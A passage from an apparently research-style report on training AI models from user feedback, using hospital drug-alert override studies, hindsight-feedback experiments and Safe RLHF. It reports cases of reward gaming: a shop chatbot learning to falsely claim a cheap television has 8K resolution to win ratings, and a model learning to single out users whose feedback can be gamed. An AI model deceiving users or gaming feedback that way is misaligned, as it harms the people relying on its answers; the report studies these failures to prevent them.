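Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, studied 18 months of alerts in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. The software showed each warning as a line of text within the order, so doctors could ignore it without clicking anything. They overrode 65,616 of 102,887 alerts, or 63.8%. Trainees overrode a larger share of alerts (64%) than senior faculty did (56%).

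Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. If hurry were the main cause, the rate would probably be higher for the sickest patients, who presumably leave doctors the least time to read. But doctors may also override fewer alerts about very sick patients because those alerts are more relevant.

Doctors' override rates can change even when the alert software stays the same. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) followed 993 doctors at one hospital for 18 months. The doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts. The override rate began to rise around the twelfth month, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise was larger for doctors who received more alerts.

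This looks like the drift in premise 1, where people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. But it's equally possible that after a year, doctors had learned which alerts were useless. Cha and colleagues didn't assess whether the overrides were right, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is correct.

### How many overrides were mistakes

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined alerts at 36 primary-care practices linked to two Boston hospitals. The alerts warned that a patient's kidneys might be too weak for the drug or dose. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts over three years. Almost half of the alerts came from 40 prescribers, who each triggered more than 20 and overrode 90.5% of them.

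The researchers then reviewed the patients' records for 289 overrides by prescribers in this group, and judged 85 appropriate and 204 inappropriate. An override was appropriate if, for example, the patient's kidney function had dipped only briefly or was close to the threshold, or if the doctor had already tried a substitute. The prescribers' most common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and the researchers judged about a third of those overrides appropriate. Past tolerance is weaker evidence that a drug is still safe if the patient's kidney function has since declined.

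A model that had learned to predict these prescribers perfectly would answer "override" in all 289 cases, because every case was an override. By the reviewers' standard, it would be wrong in 204 of them (71%), while a coin toss would be wrong in about half.

The sample contains no accepted alerts, which makes the model look worse than it would in use. If the prescribers were right every time they accepted an alert, and the sampled overrides were typical, the model would be wrong on 0.905 × 0.706, or about 64%, of all their alerts. The reviewers could also have been too strict, since they read charts without seeing the patients, and an inappropriate override doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. But overrides judged inappropriate do seem to be linked to more harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies,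 reports 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

The 71% figure applies only to kidney alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals during the same three years. Prescribers overrode about 60% of those alerts, and reviewers considered 338 of 496 sampled overrides appropriate, although the sample came from the prescribers who overrode alerts most. An assistant that copied these prescribers exactly would have been wrong in 32% of the sampled cases.

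The appropriateness of overrides varies just as much elsewhere. In the review of 23 studies, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts, from 27% to 87.5% for kidney alerts, and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. A hospital also can't safely assume that another hospital's results apply to it. Allergy overrides were mostly appropriate in the review, but in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, allergy alerts were the type that doctors most often overrode wrongly.

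A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that the alerts were false, but people use it that way. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) explicitly assumes that override rates closely approximate false-alert rates in order to compare its alerts with those of existing drug-safety systems. Under that assumption, 78% of the Boston kidney alerts would count as false, although the reviewers thought most of the sampled overrides were mistakes.

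### A model of the doctors

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained several models to predict how doctors at a Taiwanese teaching hospital would respond to alerts about drugs and diagnoses. Over ten months, about 9,200 prescriptions had triggered alerts, and removing duplicates left 6,453. Each was labelled by whether the doctor had accepted or rejected the alert. The listed inputs were the patient's sex, the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the doctor's identity.

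On data held back from training, the best model scored 0.94 on a standard measure of ranking. If someone picked one accepted and one rejected alert at random, the model would rate the accepted one as likelier to be accepted 94% of the time. Its accuracy on single alerts was 85% according to the paper's summary and 88.5% according to its results table. (The lower figure is more plausible. The model identified 87% of one kind of response and 83% of the other, and overall accuracy has to lie between those two.)

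Nobody reviewed the prescriptions, so these numbers measure only how well the model predicts the doctor's decisions, not whether those decisions were right. The model also had no blood results or list of the patient's other drugs, so it had little chance of working out whether an alert mattered.

Under the plan, the software would hide any alert the model predicted a doctor would reject, or show it without interrupting the doctor. Doctors would still get a weekly email about their alerts, which is a safeguard, but by then the patient may have been taking the drug for days.

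Using the doctor's identity as an input is more worrying, because the model can learn that a particular doctor rejects nearly all alerts and then hide nearly all of them from that doctor. In Boston, the 25 heaviest overriders rejected 95% of their kidney alerts, and the reviewers considered 72% of their sampled overrides inappropriate. A filter like this would leave those prescribers with almost no warnings. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to single out those whose feedback could be gamed, though nobody intended it to. Here the personalisation is deliberate, and the filter's designers list it among its strengths.

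A tighter error limit doesn't solve this if it's defined by the same user responses. A later American model used nearly 3.5 million alerts to predict which ones users would ignore. It had to keep 99% of the alerts that users had acted on, and it could still have cut the total by 54%. But if doctors always ignored some important alert, the model could hide it every time without breaking the limit.

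Few models of this kind have reached patients. Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, found ten studies of AI methods for improving hospital drug alerts, including the two models discussed here. Hospitals had put the alerts into practice in only two of the studies, and no one had validated any of the models at an outside hospital. The precedent therefore shows that researchers are willing to treat overrides as labels, and it shows what would happen on reviewed cases, but it doesn't show that such a filter has harmed anyone.

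### The case for fewer alerts

Doctors have a strong case for overriding alerts, and the best evidence comes from the same Seoul emergency department. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review 382 alerts from 2019 and 2020. Only 28 (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. The software applied fixed rules without considering the patient's condition, so it flagged many sensible doses. The reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate.

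A doctor in that department had to read about 13 irrelevant alerts for every relevant one. If each alert took ten seconds to read (an invented figure), the doctor would spend well over two minutes reading for each useful warning. The likely result is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many pointless warnings stop reading any of them, including the important ones. Doctors in the study wrongly ignored 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

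Park and colleagues chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, expecting them to be less relevant, so typical alerts may be more relevant than these. Their reviewers agreed only moderately about the alerts and less about the responses. Even so, some of the 382 alerts are not worth continuing to show.

It matters a great deal how the filter chooses, and the study has enough detail to compare some options:

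| Filter | Alerts shown | Relevant alerts shown | Decisions that match the reviewers' view of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows everything | 382 | 28 | 7.3% |
| Copies the doctors perfectly | 27 | 13 | 92.4% |
| Hides everything | 0 | 0 | 92.7% |
| Follows the reviewers | 28 | 28 | 100% |

A filter that copies the doctors has very high accuracy, but one that hides every alert scores slightly higher. Relevant alerts are so rare that a filter can miss all of them and still be right more than nine times in ten. Developers who judge an assistant's reminders by accuracy would have the same problem, because most checks find nothing.

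A perfect copy would also save doctors a lot of reading, but it wouldn't prevent any more mistakes on these cases. It would keep the 13 relevant alerts they already acted on and hide the 15 relevant ones they ignored, so doctors would pay better attention but no longer see the alerts that most needed it.

A filter based on relevance can do better even if it makes errors. Doctors now act on 13 of the 28 relevant alerts. Suppose the filter wrongly hid four of the 28, along with nearly all the irrelevant alerts. If doctors acted on at least 14 of the remaining 24, or 58%, patients would be better off than before. That rate seems achievable once most of the clutter is gone.

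### What an override records

Park and colleagues also found that the software's log greatly overcounted accepted alerts. It listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted because the doctor had deleted or changed the order, but many doctors then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. Counting those cases as overrides raised the number of overrides from 200 to 355, so about 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were really overrides.

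The log can also mislead in the other direction. HealthExec's report *JAMIA* describes another study of drug alerts, in which doctors at first overrode 82% of 487 alerts. Within 24 hours, they or their colleagues had changed or stopped 47% of the drugs concerned. Some of those doctors may have taken the warning seriously and dealt with it later, or the drug may have been due to stop anyway. A model trained on the first click would learn that these doctors had rejected the advice.

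When doctors override nearly every alert, developers can learn almost nothing from an override. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts from one year at an Alabama hospital. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, so an override gave almost no indication of how dangerous the allergy was. Asking for a reason helped little, because doctors at the hospital said they expected these alerts and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default.

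Masud and colleagues warn that models built on doctors' responses may perpetuate poor decisions, and suggest looking at the patient's history instead. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. The researchers estimate that hospitals could therefore suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts. This history is better evidence than a click, but it isn't fully independent, because patients presumably received some of the earlier doses after a doctor overrode the same alert. A record that a patient received a drug also doesn't show that they tolerated it.

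Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, still want to train on overrides, but only after sorting them by cause. A doctor may know something that isn't in the record, disagree on the same facts, lack time or staff, be following a local protocol, or lack the skill to do what the software recommends. They would let only genuine disagreement directly change the reward model, and would discard overrides caused by lack of time. They also give more weight to clinicians the system estimates are more capable.

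If this worked, it would remove the hurried nurse's feedback from the data. But doctors don't label their overrides with a cause, so the system has to infer it from patterns of behaviour. Singh and colleagues work at a company that is developing the method, and they haven't yet reported a test of it. Weighting by skill may not be enough either. In Boston, the reviewers accepted 33% of physicians' overrides and 22% of nurse practitioners', so they rejected about two-thirds of even the physicians' overrides.

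They also describe what they call the no-self-correction problem. Once a model stops showing a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so no new data can reveal that hiding it was a mistake. Override rates then fall, which looks like success. They recommend occasionally showing some hidden recommendations and tracking what the system no longer recommends. The potassium assistant would need the same measures, because nurses can't upvote a reminder they never see.

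### Filters that people chose

The best trial of filtered alerts selected them using a list of dangerous drug combinations, not doctors' overrides. The trial, described in the review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, included 9,887 intensive-care patients and had the software show only highly relevant interaction alerts. Patients received 12–14% fewer high-risk combinations. They also spent less time in intensive care, and staff more often monitored them properly when they did receive such a combination.

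The trial is good evidence that showing fewer alerts can make patients safer. But only five of its nine Dutch units had been using interaction alerts beforehand, so part of the benefit may have come from introducing alerts in the other four. The trial's main outcome was also how many high-risk drug combinations patients received, and such a combination doesn't always injure the patient.

There appears to be no comparable trial of a filter trained on overrides. Researchers in this field more often count how many alerts doctors accept than measure harm. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, a review covering primary and long-term care, lists only five studies with harm as the main outcome, the latest from 2020. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, a machine-learning system called MedGuard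 raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of them, a far higher rate than most rule-based systems achieve. But adding a missing diagnosis to the record counted as acceptance, and this may not change the treatment.

Overrides can still help people decide which alert rules to review. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used a model of users' responses to suggest changes to the alert rules, according to VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024). One pattern was that users were less likely to accept a breast cancer screening alert for a patient in a hospice. People can readily see why and decide whether to change the rule.

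Of 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. Those 96 would have removed 9.3% of nearly three million alerts. Only about one suggestion in 18 had this support, which is a good reason not to apply suggestions automatically, although the others weren't necessarily bad. AMIA's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) gives the decision to a working group, which follows override rates and users' comments to find alerts to delete or edit. Similarly, doctors at the hospital in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* ranked the alerts they disliked, and the safety department removed two types it considered low-risk.

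### Google's effective false positives

Programmers get similar warnings from static analysis tools, which scan code for likely mistakes without running it. Google's book on software engineering counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it, so a correct warning can count as false if its wording confused them or they thought it unimportant. According to Quinn Slack's *Notes on code security at Google*, a new check at Google must produce fewer than 10% effective false positives. Doctors overrode at least 46% of alerts in every drug-alert system in the review of 23 studies, so none of those systems would meet Google's limit.

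The definition is a sensible measure of whether a tool works. A warning that nobody acts on prevents nothing, even if it is correct, and it makes people less likely to read the next one. The definition also puts the burden of fixing ignored warnings on the people who wrote the check, who may find that a clearer message solves the problem.

Ignored warnings are a good reason to delete a check if the developers understood the warning and would soon suffer from the fault themselves, if a later test would catch the fault, or if the warning reaches the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about patients' home medicines that appeared when doctors opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part. Doctors were right to override it, and the hospital could tell from the overrides alone that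 something was broken.

The inference fails for a warning about a security flaw that might expose customers' data a year later. The developer who ignores it probably won't see the harm, much like a nurse who skips a useful but rarely needed check that protects someone else. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, makes a similar point about the "fix rate", the share of warnings that lead to a change in the code. It describes the fix rate as effective for finding rules that perform poorly, but notes a disadvantage in using it to judge a rule's value.

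By Google's definition, 78% of the Boston kidney alerts were effective false positives. A team using this definition would correctly conclude that the alerts weren't working, but it would still have to check some patients' records to find out whether to delete the rule or rewrite the message. The assistant's developer has the same choice if nurses keep ignoring the line about the second check, and could shorten the line or move it above the infusion rate before considering dropping it.

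## Collecting feedback that registers later harm

Hurried users often dismiss steps that matter, but a developer who stopped training on their reactions would lose a lot of useful information. Users notice when an assistant has misread an order or quoted a limit that the hospital changed last month, and often nobody else can tell the developer.

### Is feedback from chat logs too noisy?

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested whether users' complaints improve training. The researchers took conversations in which a user had complained about an answer and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either with the complaint or from the original request alone. They trained two small models on 20,000 answers of one kind or the other. Training on the answers written with the complaints gave better results in three of four comparisons on a test of 80 short questions, but worse results in all four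 on a test with longer, more detailed requests. In one of those four, the score was 31.8 instead of 51.7. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the grading hides much of the benefit. They had a model damage good answers to 500 hard questions in four ways, and asked a larger and a smaller model to repair them with or without a user's comment. One kind of damage removed a crucial detail. For example, a database command lost the condition that limited it to deleting inactive accounts, so it would delete every account. When a comment explained the fix, the smaller model repaired 79% of these omissions instead of 48%, and the larger one 95% instead of 85%. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, comments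 raised the smaller model's repair rate from 26% to 53% and the larger one's from 70% to 89%.

An AI judge then compared the repairs. In the real cases where only the repair made with the comment worked, the judge picked that repair 54% of the time for the smaller model and 34% for the larger one. Otherwise it preferred the failed repair or called a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that the judge favoured changes of style over corrections. The 2025 experiment also relied on AI graders, so it may have missed real improvements.

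This probably explains part of the disagreement. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on the comments, and their automatic test of whether a repair had worked agreed poorly with human checkers on the real conversations (kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The comments on the damaged answers also came from the model that had damaged them. It had a record of what was missing, whereas a nurse may not notice that Answer A leaves out the second check. Still, complaints that name a fault are worth collecting, and a developer shouldn't let an AI judge dismiss them.

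Extracting more information from each reaction doesn't solve this. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions (2026)* describes a method that compares the probability a model assigns to each word of its answer with and without the user's next message as context. If the user writes "I said YES or NO only", the extra words become less likely, and training discourages them. A nurse who replied "just the rate" would discourage the line about the second nurse in the same way. What the method calls hindsight includes only the next message, so it would miss harm that appears later.

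### Rating an answer after the outcome

Hindsight feedback, in the fuller sense, is a rating that someone gives after learning what an answer led to, or after seeing a simulation of it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed a way to collect it without waiting for real consequences. Their main experiment works like this:

1. A language model plays a customer who asks a shop's chatbot which of three products meets a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has the specifications and the customer doesn't.
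2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. A "world model", a language model that simulates consequences, reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer compares two such shops and chooses the one that gave better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices by the usual methods.

Ordinary training leaves out the third step, so the chatbot can win customers by claiming that the cheapest television has 8K resolution. They choose before they find out that the claim is false. With the third step, the chatbot gains nothing from the false claim, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product.

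After ordinary training, a chatbot built on Llama 2 7B received an average customer rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' true benefit was −0.71. An unsuitable purchase counted as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable one as up to 1, depending on the price. Training with hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the benefit to 0.18. The simulation didn't have to be especially good, since the benefit was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself.

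Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots built on the newer Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
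| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is good evidence for hindsight ratings where bad answers usually lead to visibly bad results, although the purchases were part of an online study and the losses were presumably imaginary.

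Liang and colleagues also show mathematically why it helps to look further ahead. If a rater sees N steps of consequences, whatever comes later can change the comparison between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

Here R is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one step, and γ is how much each step counts compared with the one before it. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20, and 0.05 when N is 50. Hindsight therefore helps a lot with delayed harm but much less with rare harm, because each rater still sees only one possible future.

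In nearly every simulated future, the potassium patient is fine. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons for each training task. With that many comparisons and the invented risk of one harm in 2,000 drips started without the second check, about five raters would see a harmed patient. If 58.5% of nurses would otherwise choose Answer A, and all five of those raters chose B, A's share would fall only to 58.47%.

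A developer could instead tell raters how often harm occurs, for example that five in 10,000 drips started this way injured someone. But the developer needs a reliable source for that figure, because a language model can write a plausible account of a mistyped pump rate without reliable information on how often nurses make that mistake. If the model's accounts show harm too often, raters will reward unnecessary checks.

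The method can also miss omissions. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a suitable one at $950 and called it the only option, although another suitable one cost $770. The simulated outcome covered only the product the customer bought, so it didn't reveal the cheaper one. Similarly, a nurse who learned that the patient was well still wouldn't know about the missing check.

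Where developers can observe real consequences, these would be better than simulated ones. Kongsilp proposes learning from what people do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, but hasn't tested this. On a ward, a nurse correcting the pump rate ten minutes after starting a drip would be a similar sign, and much more common than an injury.

### Asking what the user approved of

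A single thumbs-up combines several judgements. The developer could ask separately whether the answer was quick to use, whether anything in it was wrong, and whether it left out a check that the user would expect a careful colleague to mention. The nurse could then praise A's speed and still report that it lacked the second check. A reward model trained on these separate ratings could learn that users like brevity without learning that they dislike the check.

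Kongsilp's results with simulated shoppers give some support for separating the questions. An early version of the program that interpreted the shoppers' reactions scored them immediately, and it counted thanks such as "thank you so much for trying" as success. A later version first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict on the result. It wrongly classified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%. Its greater caution also made it miss more real approval, and it might do less well with real people because Kongsilp designed it with these shoppers' failures in mind.

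But people may not bother to explain themselves. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that doctors in the two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode, and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. They typed their own response in under 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those responses were nonsense such as "CCCC".

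More specific options seem to get better answers. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient. These reasons are more useful than a bare override because someone can later check whether the doctor did what they said. The developer should do this, since some doctors may have picked a respectable option just to close the alert.

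The content of complaints can also be more informative than their number. Researchers at Partners HealthCare, an American hospital group, read the comments clinicians typed when overriding alerts. Extract Systems' *identifying broken clinical decision support alerts using natural language processing*, a summary of their study, reports that 62 of the 120 alert rules were broken and another 13 could be improved. Ranking the rules by number of comments was worse than random order for finding broken rules. A classifier trained on the wording did best, and a simple search for "cranky" comments also did well. A developer who drops the safety steps that draw the most complaints could therefore be dropping the wrong ones.

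Users may still lack the knowledge to answer. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 regular users of AI assistants and identified four barriers to good feedback, including that people couldn't verify the assistant's answers. In a second study, 20 people gave more frequent and better feedback when the interface helped with these barriers. In the nurse's case, the form could name the step, as in "Did a second nurse check the pump?" This would also remind the nurse to get the second check, which is good for the patient but means the answers would no longer describe what happens on a ward without the reminder.

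### Sending disputed steps to experts

If many users object to a step, someone has to decide whether the step or the objection is wrong. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, reviewed the alerts that its staff most often overrode to decide this. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how a panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and technical staff discussed why the hospital needed each alert, why people overrode it, and whether it needed more work.

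The work was manageable because just 11 of about 1,500 alerts that interrupted people accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The panel reviewed eight of these and attributed four to regulatory requirements. One of the other four warned of suicidal thoughts, and nurses overrode it 98% of the time. It was triggered by diagnoses on the patient's long-term problem list, such as depression, instead of the reason for the current admission. The overrides are therefore a good reason to change what triggers the alert, rather than to ignore suicide risk.

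Another alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Overrides rose sharply when the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The panel wasn't familiar with the alert, so the researchers interviewed the people involved, learned that bedside nurses considered it outside their job, and recommended sending it silently to infection-control staff instead. The study doesn't report whether patients were better off afterwards.

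A review panel might find that the second potassium check catches mistakes that nothing else would, in which case the assistant should keep mentioning it, however many thumbs-downs it gets. If the panel instead finds that the new pumps already block dangerous rates, or that a quick look by a tired colleague protects nobody, the hospital should change its rule, and the assistant can follow the new one. An assistant that learned from votes to stop mentioning the check might end up giving the same answer, but nobody would have decided that it was safe or be watching for harm.

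The panel has to include people who do the job, because outside experts may not know what the pumps can do. It also needs cases from sources other than complaints, or it will never discuss the steps the assistant has already dropped.

### Reports that don't depend on satisfaction

Hospitals ask staff to report incidents, where something went wrong, and near misses, where someone caught a mistake before it hurt anyone. These reports can reach a developer even when the user was happy with the answer. A nurse who upvoted A can still report later that the pump was running at the wrong rate. For the report to be useful, the form would need a question about whether an assistant was involved, and someone would have to find the conversation.

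Such channels can reveal faults in software. Researchers at Partners HealthCare had earlier collected 68 cases of malfunctioning drug alerts and other warnings from American healthcare institutions. According to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, the faults were most commonly found through users' reports to help desks, safety systems and the staff who maintained the alerts. Only five were found through override comments, by chance, when a student was reading the comments for another purpose.

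Doctors also report safety problems to the makers of AI tools. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments on a program that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the notes. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians in a large US hospital system used it for 50,123 appointments. They left 467 written comments, on 0.93% of the appointments. The researchers set aside 77 as unrelated to safety and sorted the other 390 by topic. The largest group, 72 comments, concerned medication, including wrong doses and too little detail in instructions for reducing a drug. Another 59 were mostly about discussions missing from the notes, such as the risks of an operation.

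So busy professionals do sometimes complain about omissions, which is evidence against the strongest form of premise 2. But these doctors had been in the room, knew what the note should contain, and were responsible for it. A nurse who asks for a rate has no such knowledge to check the answer against.

The comments don't show how common the errors were. Only 55 of the 470 physicians wrote any, and one of them wrote 151, nearly a third of the total. A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to reflect a single specialist. Some of the comments the researchers kept were about formatting or wording. As Dai and colleagues point out, the other 415 physicians may have had safety concerns too, since a doctor can correct a note without telling anyone. A developer who treated their silence as approval would have counted any errors they had corrected as successes.

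### How many omissions would reveal one harm?

Suppose a developer could find out what happened after each answer that left out the second check. If an omission leads to harm once in 2,000 times, the chance of seeing at least one harm in n omissions is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^n

Setting this to 95% gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9995), or about 5,990. Dividing three by the risk is a convenient approximation and gives 6,000.

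One harm doesn't prove much, because patients on potassium also come to harm for other reasons. To show that the check prevents harm, the developer would have to compare omissions with a similar number of cases in which a second nurse did check:

| Aim | Cases to follow up |
|---|---|
| See one near miss, if they occur once in 100 drips | about 300 |
| See one harm, if the risk is 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 |
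| See one harm, if staff report only half of them | about 12,000 |
| Show that the check prevents harm, if it prevents all of it | about 16,000 with the check and 16,000 without |
| Show the same, if it only halves the risk | about 94,000 with and 94,000 without |

The last two rows assume the developer wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual threshold. All rows assume complete follow-up. If only 0.93% of users reported back, the rate at which physicians commented on the scribe, the developer would need about 640,000 omissions to get reports on 6,000. Those reports would probably not be a random sample.

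It would also be unethical for a developer to cause omissions in order to count the injuries, since 6,000 omissions at this risk harm three patients on average. A developer could instead study omissions that have already happened.

Near misses can help a hospital judge what the second check is worth without waiting for someone to be hurt. If a second nurse finds a wrong rate once in every 100 checks, 300 checks will probably reveal at least one. The hospital should therefore record what second nurses find before it considers letting an assistant omit the check. It would still need to estimate how many uncaught mistakes injure someone.

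### Who could collect this, and at what cost?

If the nurse used a personal account, nobody can easily connect the developer's record of the conversation to the hospital's record of the patient's outcome. A hospital that provides the assistant could connect them using pump logs, patient records and incident reports. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which followed patients for 14 days, shows that clinics can track patient outcomes while using an AI tool. But such tools usually run on business accounts, which OpenAI excludes from training by default, so the hospital would have to agree to share data with the developer.

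One hospital could take a long time to accumulate 6,000 omissions of a particular check, so several could pool their data, perhaps through a public patient-safety agency. Such an agency could also compare different companies' assistants. Software firms have an easier task because their records already show which database changes ran and whether anyone later had to restore a backup.

The time needed depends on how the hospital follows up. If one extra question takes ten seconds, 6,000 answers take about 17 hours of nursing time. If experts spend ten minutes on each patient's record, 6,000 records take 1,000 hours. The ten seconds and ten minutes are guesses. It makes sense to ask only a random sample of users, and to ask after the shift, since a nurse with three patients waiting is likely to choose whatever option closes the form. Recording why nurses override a control can also save staff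 time. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of automated medicine cabinets, describes a proposal to have nurses state their reasons for overriding the cabinet's controls so that administrators can fix technical causes. The review also mentions queues at the cabinet as a reason for workarounds.

Privacy is a harder problem, because to learn what followed an answer, someone must link a conversation to a patient and often to a nurse, who may be admitting to a skipped check. If managers can use the link to discipline people, nurses will stop reporting or say they did the check. The hospital could link the records itself, remove the nurses' names, and send the developer only totals, such as the number of drips started with and without a second check and the number of wrong rates in each group. Those totals would be enough to estimate the risk, though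 small wards would need to combine theirs so that nobody could identify a patient.

Kongsilp's models learn on the user's own device, so they don't send conversations anywhere. This protects privacy, but a device that serves one nurse can learn only from that nurse's record, which most likely still shows no harm after 200 skipped checks.

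## Training on user feedback under safety limits

Measuring how much a single reminder helps can take thousands of follow-ups, and developers are unlikely to stop updating their assistants while they wait. They can keep training on users' reactions but limit what those reactions can change.

### A fixed price for leaving out a step

The simplest method adds several rewards together, each with a fixed weight. Meta did this in its experiment with heart reactions, and Han and colleagues found that it worked reasonably well, although the heart and safety rewards were negatively correlated.

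Fixed weights amount to a price. If users like an omission enough, their approval pays for the safety it costs. Subtracting a fixed penalty from every answer that omits a step has the same weakness. In the potassium example, a penalty of about 0.66 cut the omission rate to 1%, but that figure assumed that 58.5% of the votes went to Answer A. If more nurses start voting for A, perhaps during a bad flu season, the same penalty soon becomes too small:

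| Votes for Answer A | Omission rate if the penalty stays at 0.66 | Penalty that would keep the rate at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 58.5% | 1% | 0.66 |
| 65% | 14% | 0.94 |
| 70% | 61% | 1.17 |
| 75% | 95% | 1.42 |

Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own set of prompts, which created another problem that a larger safety weight would not have solved. The safety model was trained on requests with harmful intent, and during the assistant's training it scored answers to adversarial prompts. The heart model scored answers to questions from Meta's ordinary users. A question about an infusion rate is an ordinary question, so the safety model would probably never have scored the answer.

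### A limit instead of a price

A developer can instead decide how many omissions are acceptable and let training find the penalty. This turns the task into a constrained problem:

maximise: average user reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

subject to: average cost ≤ d

Suppose an answer costs 1 if it leaves out a safety step that the situation calls for, and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the omission rate, and the developer might set the limit d at 1%. To solve the problem, developers usually combine both lines into one expression, called the Lagrangian. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the standard version, which with the distance term included is:

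L = average user reward − β × distance − λ × (average cost − d)

Here λ (lambda) is a penalty that can't fall below zero. Training alternates between two moves. It changes the assistant to raise L, and then it changes the penalty:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (average cost − d))

The number η (eta) sets the size of the change. If the assistant omits too many steps, λ rises until it gains nothing by omitting them. If the assistant is well within the limit, λ falls and user reward counts for more. In the potassium example, λ would settle at the values in the table's last column without anyone having to calculate them.

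Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They paid workers to compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. Asking separately also raised agreement between workers from 62%, when they gave one overall preference, to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety.

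After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B, fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the team's test questions, and human evaluators also found the final version more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights for the penalty, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adjustable penalty. The constraint was not the only possible cause of the fall in harmful answers, because from the second round the team also looked for prompts that made its own model answer harmfully and trained on them.

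Their cost model covered 14 categories of harm, and one of their example prompts was a question about how to become a serial killer. The model would almost certainly have rated Answer A harmless, since the rate is correct and the user didn't ask for anything harmful. Applying the method to omissions would require new cost labels from people who know which steps matter on a ward.

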